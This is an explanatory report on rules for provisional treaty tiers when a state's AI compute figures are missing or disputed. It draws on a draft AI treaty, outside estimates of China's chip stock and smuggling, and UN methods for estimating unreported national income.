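# Provisional tier classification when verified AI compute data is unavailable

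## Why an AI treaty would need provisional tiers

Provisional tier classification gives a state temporary treaty duties while nobody can yet confirm the figures that would settle its permanent ones. The problem comes up in proposals to govern artificial intelligence by treaty. Such a treaty might sort its members into tiers by AI capacity, with the same duties for every state in a tier. For example, states with large amounts of AI hardware might accept frequent inspections, while those with small amounts might file a short yearly form. The treaty would then need a rule for any state whose capacity is uncertain because its figures are missing, overdue or in dispute.

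Nobody has yet had to write a rule for assigning provisional tiers when verified AI compute data is unavailable, but institutions have written similar rules for missing data on national income, ozone-depleting chemicals and nuclear material.

### What compute is and how to count it

AI compute is the processing capacity of the specialised chips that developers use to train and run AI systems. Training a model takes an enormous number of arithmetic operations, which gradually adjust the model's internal settings. Each use of the finished model, called inference, takes further operations.

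Chips differ greatly in speed, so a simple count is a poor measure of a country's compute. Analysts instead convert each country's stock into H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same processing power. An H100 performs 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers. A state with 10,000 chips of half that speed holds 5,000 H100-equivalents.

A treaty needs a more exact definition. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on Total Processing Performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. The H100 scores 989 × 16 = 15,824. The score does not include memory, which also limits what a chip can train.

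H100-equivalents measure a stock of hardware. The size of a training run is a different quantity, the total number of operations that went into it, and engineers abbreviate these floating-point operations as FLOP. The EU's AI Act uses this count when it sets a threshold of 10^25 operations for models. The two measures are connected:

training operations = number of chips × speed per chip × share of that speed in real use × time

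Scher and colleagues calculate how long 16 H100s would take to perform a given number of operations. The chip runs about twice as fast at 8-bit precision as at 16-bit, and they assume that a developer gets half of the theoretical speed, so each chip delivers roughly 10^15 operations per second at 8-bit. At that rate, 16 chips need 7.3 days to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. A cluster of 100,000 H100s reaches 10^24 in under three hours.

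### Why duties might follow compute

That gap between two years and three hours is the main reason to grade states by compute. A state whose entire stock would need years for one large training run can do little harm with it in the short term, and resident inspectors there would cost a lot and find little. They are easier to justify in a state that could finish the same run in hours.

Compute is a stand-in for capabilities, which are what people worry about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit AI systems by their capabilities directly, but nobody can confidently predict what a system will be able to do before it is trained. Chips, by contrast, are physical objects with an unusually narrow supply chain. One company, TSMC, makes around 90 percent of the most advanced logic chips, and only ASML makes the lithography machines needed to produce them. A data centre with hundreds of thousands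 of AI chips draws about as much power as a small city, which makes it hard to hide.

Using compute this way has two problems. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability to a third each year. If that continued, a chip stock one twenty-seventh the size could provide the same capability after three years, and a tier boundary fixed in H100-equivalents would soon be out of date. Companies also rent chips across borders, so the number of chips on a state's territory can differ widely from the amount of AI work its companies do. A treaty could revise the boundary regularly and set rules for rented capacity, but both remedies would require more data, which creates more chances for data to be missing.

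### No treaty sorts states this way yet

As of December 2026, no treaty in force assigns states to tiers by their AI compute.

The most prominent AI treaty is the Council of Europe's Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, which opened for signature in September 2024. According to the think-tank study *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (GPPi, 2026), the convention obliges states that ratify it to keep AI in line with their human rights commitments and to take democratic values into account. It would take effect three months after five signatories, including at least three Council of Europe members, ratify it (JURIST, *Council of Europe opens world’s first global AI treaty for signature*, 2024). The European Union ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). In October 2026, that was still the only ratification among the 21 signatories listed in the Dutch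 Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights, Democracy*. Because of the three-month wait, the convention could not have entered into force by December.

The United States and China, which do most of the world's frontier AI development, have made only limited agreements on AI. At a summit in September 2026, they agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to hold a dialogue in November. The summit produced no major breakthroughs, according to Wu (2026) in *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*. In November, their presidents agreed that humans should stay in charge of major military decisions involving AI, but neither side has explained how that would work (Udinmwen, 2026, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*).

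The closest real example of sorting states into tiers is an export rule that the United States issued on its own. In January 2025 the Commerce Department placed countries in three tiers, each with different access to advanced American AI chips. It withdrew the rule that May. Officials had assigned the tiers based on policy, with close allies at the top and countries under US arms embargoes at the bottom. A country's tier did not depend on how many chips it had, so missing chip data could not put its placement in doubt. A treaty could also name the members of each tier. This would avoid the data problem, but the list would not change as chips moved, and states would argue over every name on it.

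### A draft with a default built in

The most useful concrete example of compute duties is the draft agreement that Scher and colleagues published in November 2025. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research organisation that regards AI far beyond human ability as a threat to human survival, and they aim to stop anyone from building it. Readers who do not share that aim can still learn from the draft's mechanisms. Scher and colleagues call their numbers best guesses.

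The draft would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24. To enforce this, the parties would have to know where the chips are. The basic unit is the "covered chip cluster", any set of AI chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 gigabytes of memory. Chips belong to the same cluster if they are in one place, are connected by links faster than 25 gigabits per second, or work on a task together. Three ordinary eight-chip servers in one building would qualify. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hobbyists would rarely exceed the threshold by accident.

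Each party would have 120 days from the agreement's entry into force to find its covered clusters, move them into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips to the Coalition Technical Body, an expert staff that coordinates checks. The register lists the chips' location, type and quantity, their serial numbers where available, and how they are connected. The party must update it at least every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving any chips. The register is a declaration, a state's own formal report of its figures. Those figures become verified data once they have passed the checks.

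The draft also deals with uncertainty about what the chips are doing. Inspectors, cameras, power measurements and repeat runs of declared work are meant to show that nobody is using a facility for banned training. When these methods do not give enough assurance, the operator must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or other approved means must continually confirm that it stays off.

This is a default presumption, a fact taken as true when nobody has proved anything either way. Doubt is enough to apply it, so nobody has to show that the operator misused the chips, and the owner bears the consequences. Scher and colleagues apply the same logic to broken chips, which count as working until the technical body certifies their destruction, and to factories, which must stop making AI chips wherever tracking is not feasible.

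Defaults can also favour a state. The draft presumes approval when one party sells AI chips to another. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a related version on the website of the book If Anyone Builds It, goes further. If a state reports a planned training run and the treaty's agency does not respond within 30 days, the run is approved unless the agency gives notice that it needs more time. A late response from the agency therefore does not hold up the state.

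All these presumptions apply to chips, factories and training runs. The draft does not grade states by capacity, so the ban and the 16-chip line are the same for a party with three clusters as for one with three thousand. The United States and China have special powers, including a veto over the technical body, but these reflect their political weight and don't reduce their duties. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, another proposal, likewise restricts the development of AI systems above a compute threshold.

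The switch-off rule would be hard to apply to tiers. An operator can turn off a doubtful chip and wait, but a state remains a member of the treaty while its figures are in doubt, and it must know which duties it has during that time. It needs a provisional classification, a tier that holds until verified data arrive or a time limit runs out.

### Three ways for figures to fail

The draft's deadlines make it easy to see how a state's figures could fall short. Suppose that a tiered treaty borrowed them.

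A party might file nothing within the 120 days. The technical body then has no figure from that state and must estimate one from outside sources or rely on an assumption.

Another party might file a good register and then miss the next 90-day update, leaving the technical body with a verified figure that is going out of date. Using that figure for another quarter is probably harmless if the country imports few chips, but it could put a country that has just opened a very large data centre in the wrong tier.

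A third kind of failure occurs when a state submits its register on time but other members do not believe it, perhaps because sales records point to more chips than the state declared. Scher and colleagues expect this between the two largest powers, each of which will assume that the other is hiding hardware. They estimate that between 100,000 and 1 million H100s have already been smuggled into China, a range wide enough to prolong a dispute. Their procedure gives the accused party 36 hours to acknowledge a concern and five days to clarify it. But a challenge inspection, a visit to a suspected site at another member's request, needs consensus on the Executive Council, whose founding members are the United States and China. Either could block an inspection of its own sites. In a tiered treaty with that voting rule, a great power's interim tier might last for years.

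The reason for the failure matters as much as its form. Some governments will be unable to report. Scher and colleagues think that clusters of 10,000 chips are fairly easy to find and that clusters below 100 may be quite difficult. Their timetable allows up to two years to find the smallest covered clusters, but the register is due after 120 days. An honest government could therefore file an incomplete register because it has not found everything, and one with a small civil service or a lot of chip smuggling would miss more. Other governments will know the figure and refuse to give it, for instance because the chips are in a military data centre.

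A government that refuses to report its AI compute has an incentive to claim that it can't, and outsiders may be unable to tell the difference. Its response to offers of help is better evidence than its statements. A state that opens its customs records and lets technicians visit its data centres is acting like one that cannot count its compute. If it turns them away, its claim is much less credible. A rule that treats both cases alike will punish weak administrations if it is severe, or reward other governments for withholding data if it is mild.

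### The four choices

Any rule for uncertain figures has to settle four questions, and existing institutions have settled them in quite different ways. To illustrate, suppose a treaty sets the boundary between light and heavy duties at 100,000 H100-equivalents. One member files no register, and outside estimates of its stock range from 60,000 to 150,000.

The treaty must specify which duties a state has while its compute data is unverified. It could apply the heavy tier, the light tier, the state's previous tier, or a separate temporary status with a few essential duties such as admitting inspectors. Over-classification, a tier too heavy for the true figures, costs the state money and exposes its secrets. Under-classification leaves a large stock of chips with too little supervision. The treaty should also specify when the interim status ends. Scher and colleagues include a possible model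 elsewhere in their draft. The head of the technical body may change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change lapses after thirty days unless the Executive Council approves it.

The treaty's presumption about the size of a state's chip stock determines who must produce the evidence to move the state out of its interim tier. If the treaty presumes a large stock, the state must show that it has fewer than 100,000 H100-equivalents. If it presumes a small one, the technical body must show that the state has more. The state's task is difficult because even showing inspectors every chip it admits to owning would not prove that there are no others. A fair rule would therefore have to list what counts as enough evidence, such as import records, electricity data and a set number of site visits.

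The treaty must decide whose estimate counts. The state being classified has an interest in a low number, and its rivals may have an interest in a high one. A technical body is the obvious neutral choice, but in the draft by Scher and colleagues even that body depends mainly on intelligence from the parties. The choice of which point in the estimated range to use also matters, because it can determine the state's duties. If the range is 60,000 to 150,000, the midpoint of 105,000 puts the state in the heavy tier, while the low end puts it in the light tier.

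If a verified figure eventually arrives, a prospective rule applies it only from the day the technical body accepts it, while a retroactive rule also applies it to the earlier period. Suppose a state spent a year in the heavy tier, but its true figure was 80,000 and it belonged in the light tier. The treaty could refund its fees, but the inspectors would still know what they saw. If the state instead spent that year in the light tier and its true figure was 140,000, it may have trained a system that the heavy tier would have forbidden, and correcting the register would not undo the training. A purely prospective rule would also reward the state in this second case for every month it withheld its figures.

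## Estimating China's AI compute from outside

China is a good test of how much a technical body could learn about a large state without that state's help. It is far ahead of every country except the United States in AI, no outside body has verified its stock of chips, and US export controls give Chinese companies a reason to hide some of what they buy. Researchers have still estimated the stock from public evidence. The most detailed work comes from Epoch AI, a research organisation that collects data on AI hardware and models.

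Counting only publicly known AI clusters underestimates China's compute. Federal Reserve staff (2026) compared countries using Epoch's records of these clusters and treated the Chinese figures as lower bounds because so little information about Chinese clusters is public. Epoch's main estimates start instead with the companies that sell the chips.

### From chip sales to owners

Nvidia, whose chips provide most of the world's AI compute, reports its revenue from AI hardware every quarter. Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip sales uses the company's remarks to investors to split this revenue among chip models, then divides each model's share by an estimated price to approximate the number sold.

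The H20, a chip that Nvidia weakened to comply with US export rules and sold in China, is a simple example. Analysts put its 2024 sales at just over $12 billion. Epoch assumes each chip sold for $10,000 to $15,000, which implies 800,000 to 1.2 million chips. An H20 has about 15 percent of an H100's rated speed, so the total is between 120,000 and 180,000 H100-equivalents.

Figures from Nvidia's chief executive allow a rough check on the method. He said the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips and 3 million newer Blackwell chips outside China by October 2025. The estimates from Epoch's model were 4.3 million and 2.54 million.

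The next step is to assign the chips to owners. For the big American buyers, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for chip ownership combines Nvidia's statements about its largest customers with analysts' estimates and the customers' spending reports. China's chips are easier to assign because export rules led Nvidia to design three chip models for Chinese customers. Epoch assigns all of these to China and adds 10 to 20 percent of the older A100s that Nvidia sold before the first controls in 2022. The median estimate for Nvidia compute that reached China through official channels is 400,000 H100-equivalents.

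For Huawei, the largest Chinese maker, Epoch relies on other analysts' conflicting estimates of how many Ascend chips the company produced. For 2025, the research firm SemiAnalysis gives about 800,000, mostly the stronger 910C model. The brokerage Bernstein gives 700,000, half of them the weaker 910B. The US Commerce Department gives only 200,000. Epoch mostly follows SemiAnalysis, whose work is the most detailed, and suggests that the Commerce figure may cover only chips made entirely within China's own supply chain. Its estimates for Huawei are 180,000 H100-equivalents for 2024 (range 130,000 to 240,000) and 530,000 for 2025 (range 450,000 to 620,000).

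That last range is narrower than the disagreement behind it. Even if all 200,000 chips in the Commerce figure were 910Cs, they would amount to only about 155,000 H100-equivalents. The lowest number comes from the government of China's main rival. A government that wants to show that its export controls work has a reason to give a low figure, so a technical body can't assume that rivals always exaggerate.

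The Nvidia and Huawei estimates add up to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of world compute at the end of 2025, less than any one of the top American cloud companies. This excludes smuggled chips, capacity that Chinese companies rent abroad, and chips from China's smaller makers, which add about 200,000 H100-equivalents according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?* in ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology and policy. Some of these makers' chips are easy to count. Cambricon, for example, is listed on the Shanghai stock exchange, and its annual report gives the number of chips it sold.

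All these totals use the chips' rated speeds. Huawei's chips may run slower than rated in practice. The H20 has a lot of memory, so it is better at running trained models than you would expect from its rated speed.

### Two estimates of smuggled chips

Smugglers have to take a chip out of a lawful supply chain and then get it to a buyer in China. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates the total smuggled twice, once from each step.

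On the export side, the researchers listed cases from indictments and press investigations in 2024 and 2025. These total about 282,000 H100-equivalents, nearly nine-tenths of which come from two cases. In one, US prosecutors accuse employees of the server maker Supermicro of diverting $2.5 billion of Nvidia hardware to a company that sent it on to China. In the other, the Singaporean cloud company Megaspeed imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, but Nvidia found only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites.

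Courts have not yet tested most of these allegations, and some of the chips may never have reached China, but many smugglers were probably never caught. Epoch assumes that investigators detected between 10 and 80 percent of diverted compute, with a median of 25 percent. This assumption affects the estimate more than any single case does. A 10 percent detection rate would mean ten times as much diversion as the known cases show, while an 80 percent rate would mean only a quarter more. After these adjustments, the export-side estimate is 530,000 H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 180,000 to 1.6 million.

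At the Chinese end, Epoch multiplies the number of sellers by the number of chips each one sells. Reporters found 70 to 100 sellers in 2024, and Epoch assumes 38 to 150 for that year. The volume per seller is much less certain, ranging from about 200 to 12,000 chips a year. Some buyers arrange their own imports, so Epoch scales the result up, assuming that about 82 percent of the chips pass through middlemen. This gives 700,000 H100-equivalents, with a range of 230,000 to 2.3 million.

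Epoch then averaged the two simulations, giving more weight to the export end. The combined estimate is 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled through the end of 2025, with a 90 percent range of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The median is about a third of China's total compute. At the top of the range, smugglers would have supplied more than half of it. The combined range is narrower than that of either simulation, but some of the narrowing comes from the averaging itself. A few cases also appear in both sets of evidence, so the true uncertainty is probably somewhat larger.

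An earlier estimate covers only 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, gives a median of 140,000 chips and a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. Epoch's estimate for the same year is 169,000 chips, with a range of 66,000 to 440,000. The medians are close, but Epoch took its assumptions about sellers from the CNAS model, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if the estimates were independent.

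ChinaTalk also built on the CNAS work, and its results show how unstable such estimates are. Its simulation first gave a median of 240,000 H100-equivalents smuggled in 2025, but the median rose 30 percent, to 312,000, after news of the Supermicro case broke. A technical body using this method would have to expect a single indictment to change a state's figure by that much, and the treaty would have to say whether the state's tier changed too.

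Trade statistics provide separate evidence. In September 2026, Epoch AI reported in *Geopolitics of AI* that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports to China. The gap is consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips. This evidence is useful to a technical body because the larger figure comes from China's own customs service, so it is harder for China to dismiss.

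### Finding the buildings

A technical body that knows who bought the chips may still not know where they are. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compared two of Epoch's datasets in July 2026. Epoch had traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide to specific companies, but it had located the facilities for only 15 percent of the total. Of the 4.5 million without a named owner, 1.12 million belonged to Chinese buyers as a group. The paper describes these figures as numbers of chips, though Epoch's world total of about 20 million is in H100-equivalents.

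The 15 percent figure is already out of date. By September 2026, Epoch AI's *AI data centers* explorer covered an estimated 44 percent of world compute at 86 sites. Epoch was looking for large facilities, so neither figure is an upper limit on what a determined search could find.

Small data centres are harder to identify from satellite images. Above about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100s, a data centre needs cooling equipment that is large and unusual for a building of its size. A site with 1,000 H100-equivalents can use the same kind of chiller as a hospital or supermarket, and one with 100 fits inside a 12-metre container. Koopmanschap and Barten take the 10-megawatt limit from a single study, in which a program that sorts satellite images found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. The largest of those four drew 3.2 megawatts, so the study included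 no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, and the real limit may be lower.

The limit also depends on which chips the site uses. Epoch's power figures for Nvidia's B200, a newer chip that smugglers favour, imply that a 10-megawatt site could hold about 12,000 H100-equivalents. Huawei's chips use more electricity for the same work, so a site of that size would hold fewer than 5,000 H100-equivalents. Smuggled B200s, which are the least documented chips, are therefore also the easiest to hide.

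This matters most for states close to a tier boundary. Satellites might miss ten sites with 9,000 H100-equivalents each, or 90,000 in total. If a government deliberately hides a site, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out a single facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. China has more than a million by any reasonable count, so such a site would change its total by less than a tenth.

Estimates for large sites are uncertain too. Huawei's data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia holds about 81,000 H100-equivalents, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* page, updated in November 2026. That is about 7 percent of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch's researchers inferred that buildings were in use when satellite images showed signs of moving cooling fans or, in one case, cars parked outside. On this evidence, capacity rose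 from 19,000 H100-equivalents in June 2025 to 41,000 in May 2026 and doubled again by August.

Satellimages cannot show which chips are in the racks or how many racks are empty. Epoch assumes that about 76 percent of the racks are full, based on a reported rate for the surrounding district. If every rack were full, the buildings would hold about 107,000 H100-equivalents. If a country had no other data centres, this assumption alone would determine whether the country fell above or below a 100,000 boundary.

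### Owner, location or user

The estimates so far mostly count chips by owner. A treaty could also count the chips on a state's territory or the chips its companies use, which would change China's total a good deal.

In December 2025, the Chinese technology company Tencent signed a $1.2 billion contract to use 15,000 B200 chips through a cloud company in Japan, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026). The chips are equivalent to roughly 37,000 H100s. If the provider owns them, they count towards Japan's total when compute is assigned by owner, China's when it is assigned by user, and the host country's when it is assigned by location. Such deals are legal under US law. Chinese customers in Southeast Asia have reserved capacity for five to seven years at a time.

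Epoch published its first count of AI compute by location in October 2026 and updated the data in November. The count uses customs records and estimates of domestic production. Since 2022, 72 percent of AI compute has ended up in the United States and about 10 percent in China, including chips made there. China's share is about twice its share in the ownership data. Smuggling could explain much of the difference, since adding Epoch's median estimate for smuggled chips raises China's share in the ownership data to nearly 9 percent. The customs data also run further into 2026.

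Counting the compute that Chinese companies use, wherever it is located, gives the highest figure. ChinaTalk estimates that these companies had access to 2.8 million H100-equivalents, with a 90 percent range of 1.8 million to 4.8 million. About 1.03 million of these (range 600,000 to 1.8 million) are in data centres abroad. A colleague's separate estimate, based on the compute needs of Chinese AI models, was also about 2.8 million. Both estimates involve so much guesswork that the match could easily be luck.

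Outsiders know very little about how much compute China rents. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) could only narrow the amount to between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The low figure is the sum of reported deals, and the high one is roughly everything that cloud companies had available to rent. King thinks the true amount is probably near the low end. The cloud companies could resolve much of this uncertainty from their own records, but they do not publish how much they rent to Chinese customers.

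ChinaTalk doubts that Chinese companies can use distant data centres for large training runs, because of communication delays. But the Carnegie Endowment reports that Alibaba and ByteDance have already used Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia to train their latest language models. Leaving rented chips out of the count would therefore be hard to justify in a treaty about dangerous training.

| What the count includes | Estimate for China | Source |
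|---|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own, without smuggling | About 1.1 million H100-equivalents, just over 5% of the world total, end of 2025 | Epoch AI |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | About 1.8 million (roughly 1.4 to 2.7 million), end of 2025 | Sum of estimates by Epoch AI |
| Chips located in China | About 10% of world compute since 2022 | Epoch AI |
| Chips that Chinese companies can use, including those abroad | 2.8 million (1.8 to 4.8 million) | ChinaTalk |

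A reader's comment under ChinaTalk's article cites a Chinese government speech that put the country's AI compute at 1,590,000 petaflops at the end of 2025 (one petaflop is a thousand trillion operations per second). This is about 1.6 million H100-equivalents if the figure refers to 16-bit operations, but only about 800,000 if it refers to 8-bit operations, which is less than the official sales alone would suggest. Unless the treaty prescribes a number format, a state could halve its apparent stock, without lying, by choosing a favourable one.

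The best way to count compute depends on what the heavier tier requires. Inspection duties fit a count by location, because the host country has to admit inspectors to a data centre. Rules on who may train large models depend more on which company uses the compute, because that company's home government can license it and demand its records. A single count for both purposes would produce strange results. For example, Malaysia could land in the heaviest tier because of data centres that American companies own and Chinese companies use, while the American and Chinese governments carried no extra duties for them.

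Estimating how much compute a developer uses is hard even when companies are fairly open. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) covers five American developers and gives a range of 1 million to 2.5 million H100-equivalents for Google DeepMind at the end of 2025. Google publishes financial accounts, but outsiders still have to guess how it divides its chips among DeepMind, its other products and its cloud customers.

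### When the uncertainty would change a tier

If the tier boundary were 100,000 H100-equivalents, this uncertainty would not affect China's tier. The low end of ChinaTalk's range puts China's legal purchases of foreign chips at 395,000 H100-equivalents, so a technical body could place China in the heavy tier without resolving the questions about smuggling, rented capacity or hidden sites.

A boundary at 2 million would be much harder to apply. China would fall below it on official purchases alone, but including smuggled chips gives a range that crosses it. Including rented capacity raises the central estimate well above the boundary, although the low end of ChinaTalk's range is still below. More evidence on smuggling could narrow the range, but the technical body would still not know whether to count rented chips. The treaty would have to specify that in advance, along with a rule for classifying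 a country whose range straddles a boundary.

Most other countries would be harder to estimate than China. Their buyers use the same Nvidia models as everyone else, so analysts cannot assign a whole product line to them, and fewer investigations are available. Koopmanschap and Barten note that 3.36 million of the chips in Epoch's data, more than thirty times the 100,000 boundary, belong to an unsorted group of smaller companies and unknown owners outside China. Customs data can help, but one country's figures can be very wrong, as the gap between the Chinese and Malaysian records shows.

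All these figures also go out of date quickly. In October 2026, Epoch AI reported in its *AI chips* overview that the computing power of newly sold chips had grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. Epoch AI also estimates that the total stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. A state that reported 80,000 H100-equivalents and grew at that pace would pass 100,000 after about 74 days, before its next 90-day update was due. National stocks grow in jumps, as Horinger did, so the average rate is a poor guide to any one state, but it shows that a verified figure from a year ago may be less useful than a rough estimate from last month.

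A treaty could avoid some of this by setting its boundaries as shares of world compute. China's share by ownership has fallen over time even as its stock has grown, so the two kinds of boundary could move it in opposite directions. But with shares, every state's tier depends on an estimate of the world total. In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Changelog* (2026) recorded a correction of about 1 million H100-equivalents because some of Oracle's chips had been counted twice. The mistake was almost as large as China's official stock, but it changed China's share by only about a quarter of a percentage point.

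## UN budget shares: estimates for states that send no figures

National income is much easier to estimate than a stock of AI chips, because most governments publish it. Even so, the United Nations, which divides its budget among its members by income, has to fill gaps in the data for dozens of states each time it sets their shares. It still gives every state a share on schedule, so its method is a useful model for a treaty body with incomplete data.

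Each member pays a fixed percentage of the UN's regular budget. These percentages, called the scale of assessments, cover 193 states, add up to 100 and are normally set for three years. They are meant to reflect capacity to pay, and the calculation starts from gross national income (GNI), which is everything a country's residents and companies earn at home and abroad. From 2025 to 2027 the United States pays 22 percent and China 20.004 percent. The smallest share is 0.001 percent, which cost $31,509 in 2024.

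The United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2024) sets out the calculation. Statisticians convert each country's income into dollars and calculate two averages, one over the latest three years and one over the latest six. For both, they deduct part of the foreign debt of developing countries, give a discount to countries with low income per person, and add the discounted amount to the shares of richer countries. They then apply a minimum share of 0.001 percent, a maximum of 0.01 percent for the least developed countries, and a maximum of 22 percent for any country. A state's final rate is the average of the two resulting shares.

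The limits keep many data errors from changing what a state pays. Bangladesh pays 0.01 percent of the budget but would pay 0.169 percent without the limits, so its true income could be far below the estimate without changing its bill.

### Who estimates, who reviews and who decides

The Statistics Division, an office of the UN Secretariat, collects the figures and estimates any that are missing. The Committee on Contributions, a body of 18 experts, reviews the data and prepares the scale. It also advises on appeals and on the rates for new members, according to the United Nations' *Committee on Contributions* page. The General Assembly, where all member states sit, then adopts the scale.

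The UN General Assembly's *Scale of assessments for the apportionment of the expenses* (2024) reaffirms that the final decision belongs to the Assembly. It also requires the Committee, as a technical body, to work strictly from "reliable, verifiable and comparable data". In practice, the Assembly's December resolution adopted all 193 rates unchanged from the table the Committee produced in June.

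Governments have more influence over the method. The Assembly chooses the averaging periods, the size of the discount and the limits. In 2000 it settled on the mix of three- and six-year averages as a compromise between states that wanted shorter periods and those that wanted longer ones. Under a compute treaty, governments could likewise negotiate the method in advance and have technical staff apply it. That would leave less room to haggle over a country's estimate once everyone knew which tier it implied.

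### From the questionnaire to the estimate

Every year the Statistics Division sends a questionnaire to national statistical offices. If a country doesn't return a full answer, the Division contacts it directly. The staff then look for official figures in other sources, mainly the International Monetary Fund (IMF) and the World Bank, but also the UN's regional commissions and the country's own publications. They make their own estimate only if these sources leave a gap.

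In June 2024, the income figures available for the 2025–2027 scale came from these sources, according to the United Nations:

| Income year | Questionnaire | IMF or World Bank | Other official sources | Estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | 147 | 40 | 2 | 4 |
| 2018 | 146 | 41 | 2 | 4 |
| 2019 | 144 | 43 | 2 | 4 |
| 2020 | 133 | 48 | 2 | 10 |
| 2021 | 124 | 50 | 2 | 17 |
| 2022 | 104 | 51 | 2 | 36 |

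For 2022, only 104 of the 193 members had answered directly, and the Division had to estimate gross national income (GNI) for 36. Most of those 36 had official figures for gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces within its borders. GNI is GDP plus the income that residents receive from abroad, minus the income that foreigners earn in the country. The two are usually fairly close, so the Division could start most of its estimates from an official figure.

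The UN does not penalize a state for sending no figures. The Division tries to estimate the state's actual income and adds no margin to discourage non-reporting. A state that fails to pay its contributions, however, loses its vote in the Assembly once its arrears reach two years' contributions, unless the Assembly accepts that the causes were beyond its control.

The UN estimates the income that raises a state's bill whether or not the state cooperates, but it generally expects some evidence of the debt that lowers it. A state can therefore lose its debt deduction by not sending figures. Most of the debt figures come from a World Bank database, but 11 states that qualified for the deduction in 2024 were not in it. The UN asked them for figures, and three supplied them. For states that did not respond, the Division made an estimate only if they had previously reported debt for at least one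 year of the period. The others got no deduction, although this made no difference to several that were already paying the minimum.

A compute treaty could divide the work in the same way. The technical body would estimate the chip stock of a state that didn't report, and the state would have to document any reductions, such as broken or re-exported chips. But making the estimate would be harder than it is for the UN. A government that ignores the UN's questionnaire often still gives its figures to the IMF or the World Bank. No comparable institution collects official figures on AI chips, so the technical body would reach the last resort much sooner, and it would have no equivalent of GDP to start from.

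The UN has also chosen what to measure partly by what states report. A working group agreed in 1995 that gross national disposable income would in theory be a better guide to capacity to pay, because it includes transfers such as money migrants send home. But by June 2024 only 65 states had supplied that figure for 2022, and together they paid 39 percent of the budget. The UN still uses gross national income (GNI). A treaty that counted compute by user would face the same problem, since outsiders know much less about who rents chips than about who buys them.

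Figures submitted on time may still not be comparable. Five states compile their national accounts under a standard from 1968, while the other 188 use the 1993 or 2008 version. The newer standards measure an economy's output more accurately. Chip figures that don't specify a number format have a more serious version of this problem.

### Why the newest year is the weakest

Statistical offices usually publish a provisional figure, then a revised one and then a final one, and some take years to finish. The most recent year therefore has the most gaps. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Committee on Contributions* (2017), in December 2016 the Division had to estimate 2015 income for 48 states but 2010 income for only seven.

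The UN could avoid most of these estimates by using older data, but the scale would then be more out of date. It accepts a two-year lag as the best available compromise. When the Committee prepared the current scale in 2024, its newest figures were for 2022. When states pay their 2027 bills, the newest income data behind them will be five years old and the oldest ten.

Averaging reduces the effect of a bad estimate. Income for 2022 makes up a third of the three-year average and a sixth of the six-year average. The final rate is the midpoint of the two results, so 2022 has a weight of about a quarter, as do 2020 and 2021. The years 2017 to 2019 each have a weight of about one-twelfth. If the Division overestimated a country's 2022 income by 10 percent, the combined average would be only about 2.5 percent too high.

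The low-income discount then magnifies the error, because a higher income estimate both raises a poor country's share of world income and shrinks its discount. For a country with 60 percent of the world's average income per person, overestimating its income by 10 percent in every year would raise the calculated rate by about 18 percent.

Long averages suit national income because it usually changes slowly. World GDP in dollars grew by an average of 4.7 percent a year between 2017 and 2022, while the world's stock of AI compute roughly tripled in 2025. At that pace, a two-year lag would miss a ninefold increase, and a six-year average would mostly describe hardware that is now a tiny part of the stock. A compute treaty could borrow the UN's order of sources, but it would need much more recent data.

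In 2025, states were still sending their figures late. That June, the Committee again recommended that the Assembly call on members to return their questionnaires on time, according to the United Nations' *Sessions* page.

### What happens when better figures arrive

Rule 160 of the Assembly's rules of procedure bars a general revision of the scale for at least three years, unless states' relative capacity to pay has clearly and substantially changed. A better estimate of a state's income therefore does not normally change its rate before the next scale.

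The averaging periods overlap, so a correction to an older year can still affect the next scale. The scale for 2022–2024 covered income from 2014 to 2019, and the current one covers 2017 to 2022. For the shared years, 2017 to 2019, the Division included revisions that states had made since the previous scale and replaced some of its own estimates with official data.

The Committee compared revised data with the figures behind scales that the Assembly had already approved, and found that some states would have had significantly different rates. But corrections apply only to future rates. The Committee's account of the method includes no step for refunding a state that paid too much or charging one that paid too little, whereas the European Union can bill its members for past errors in their contributions.

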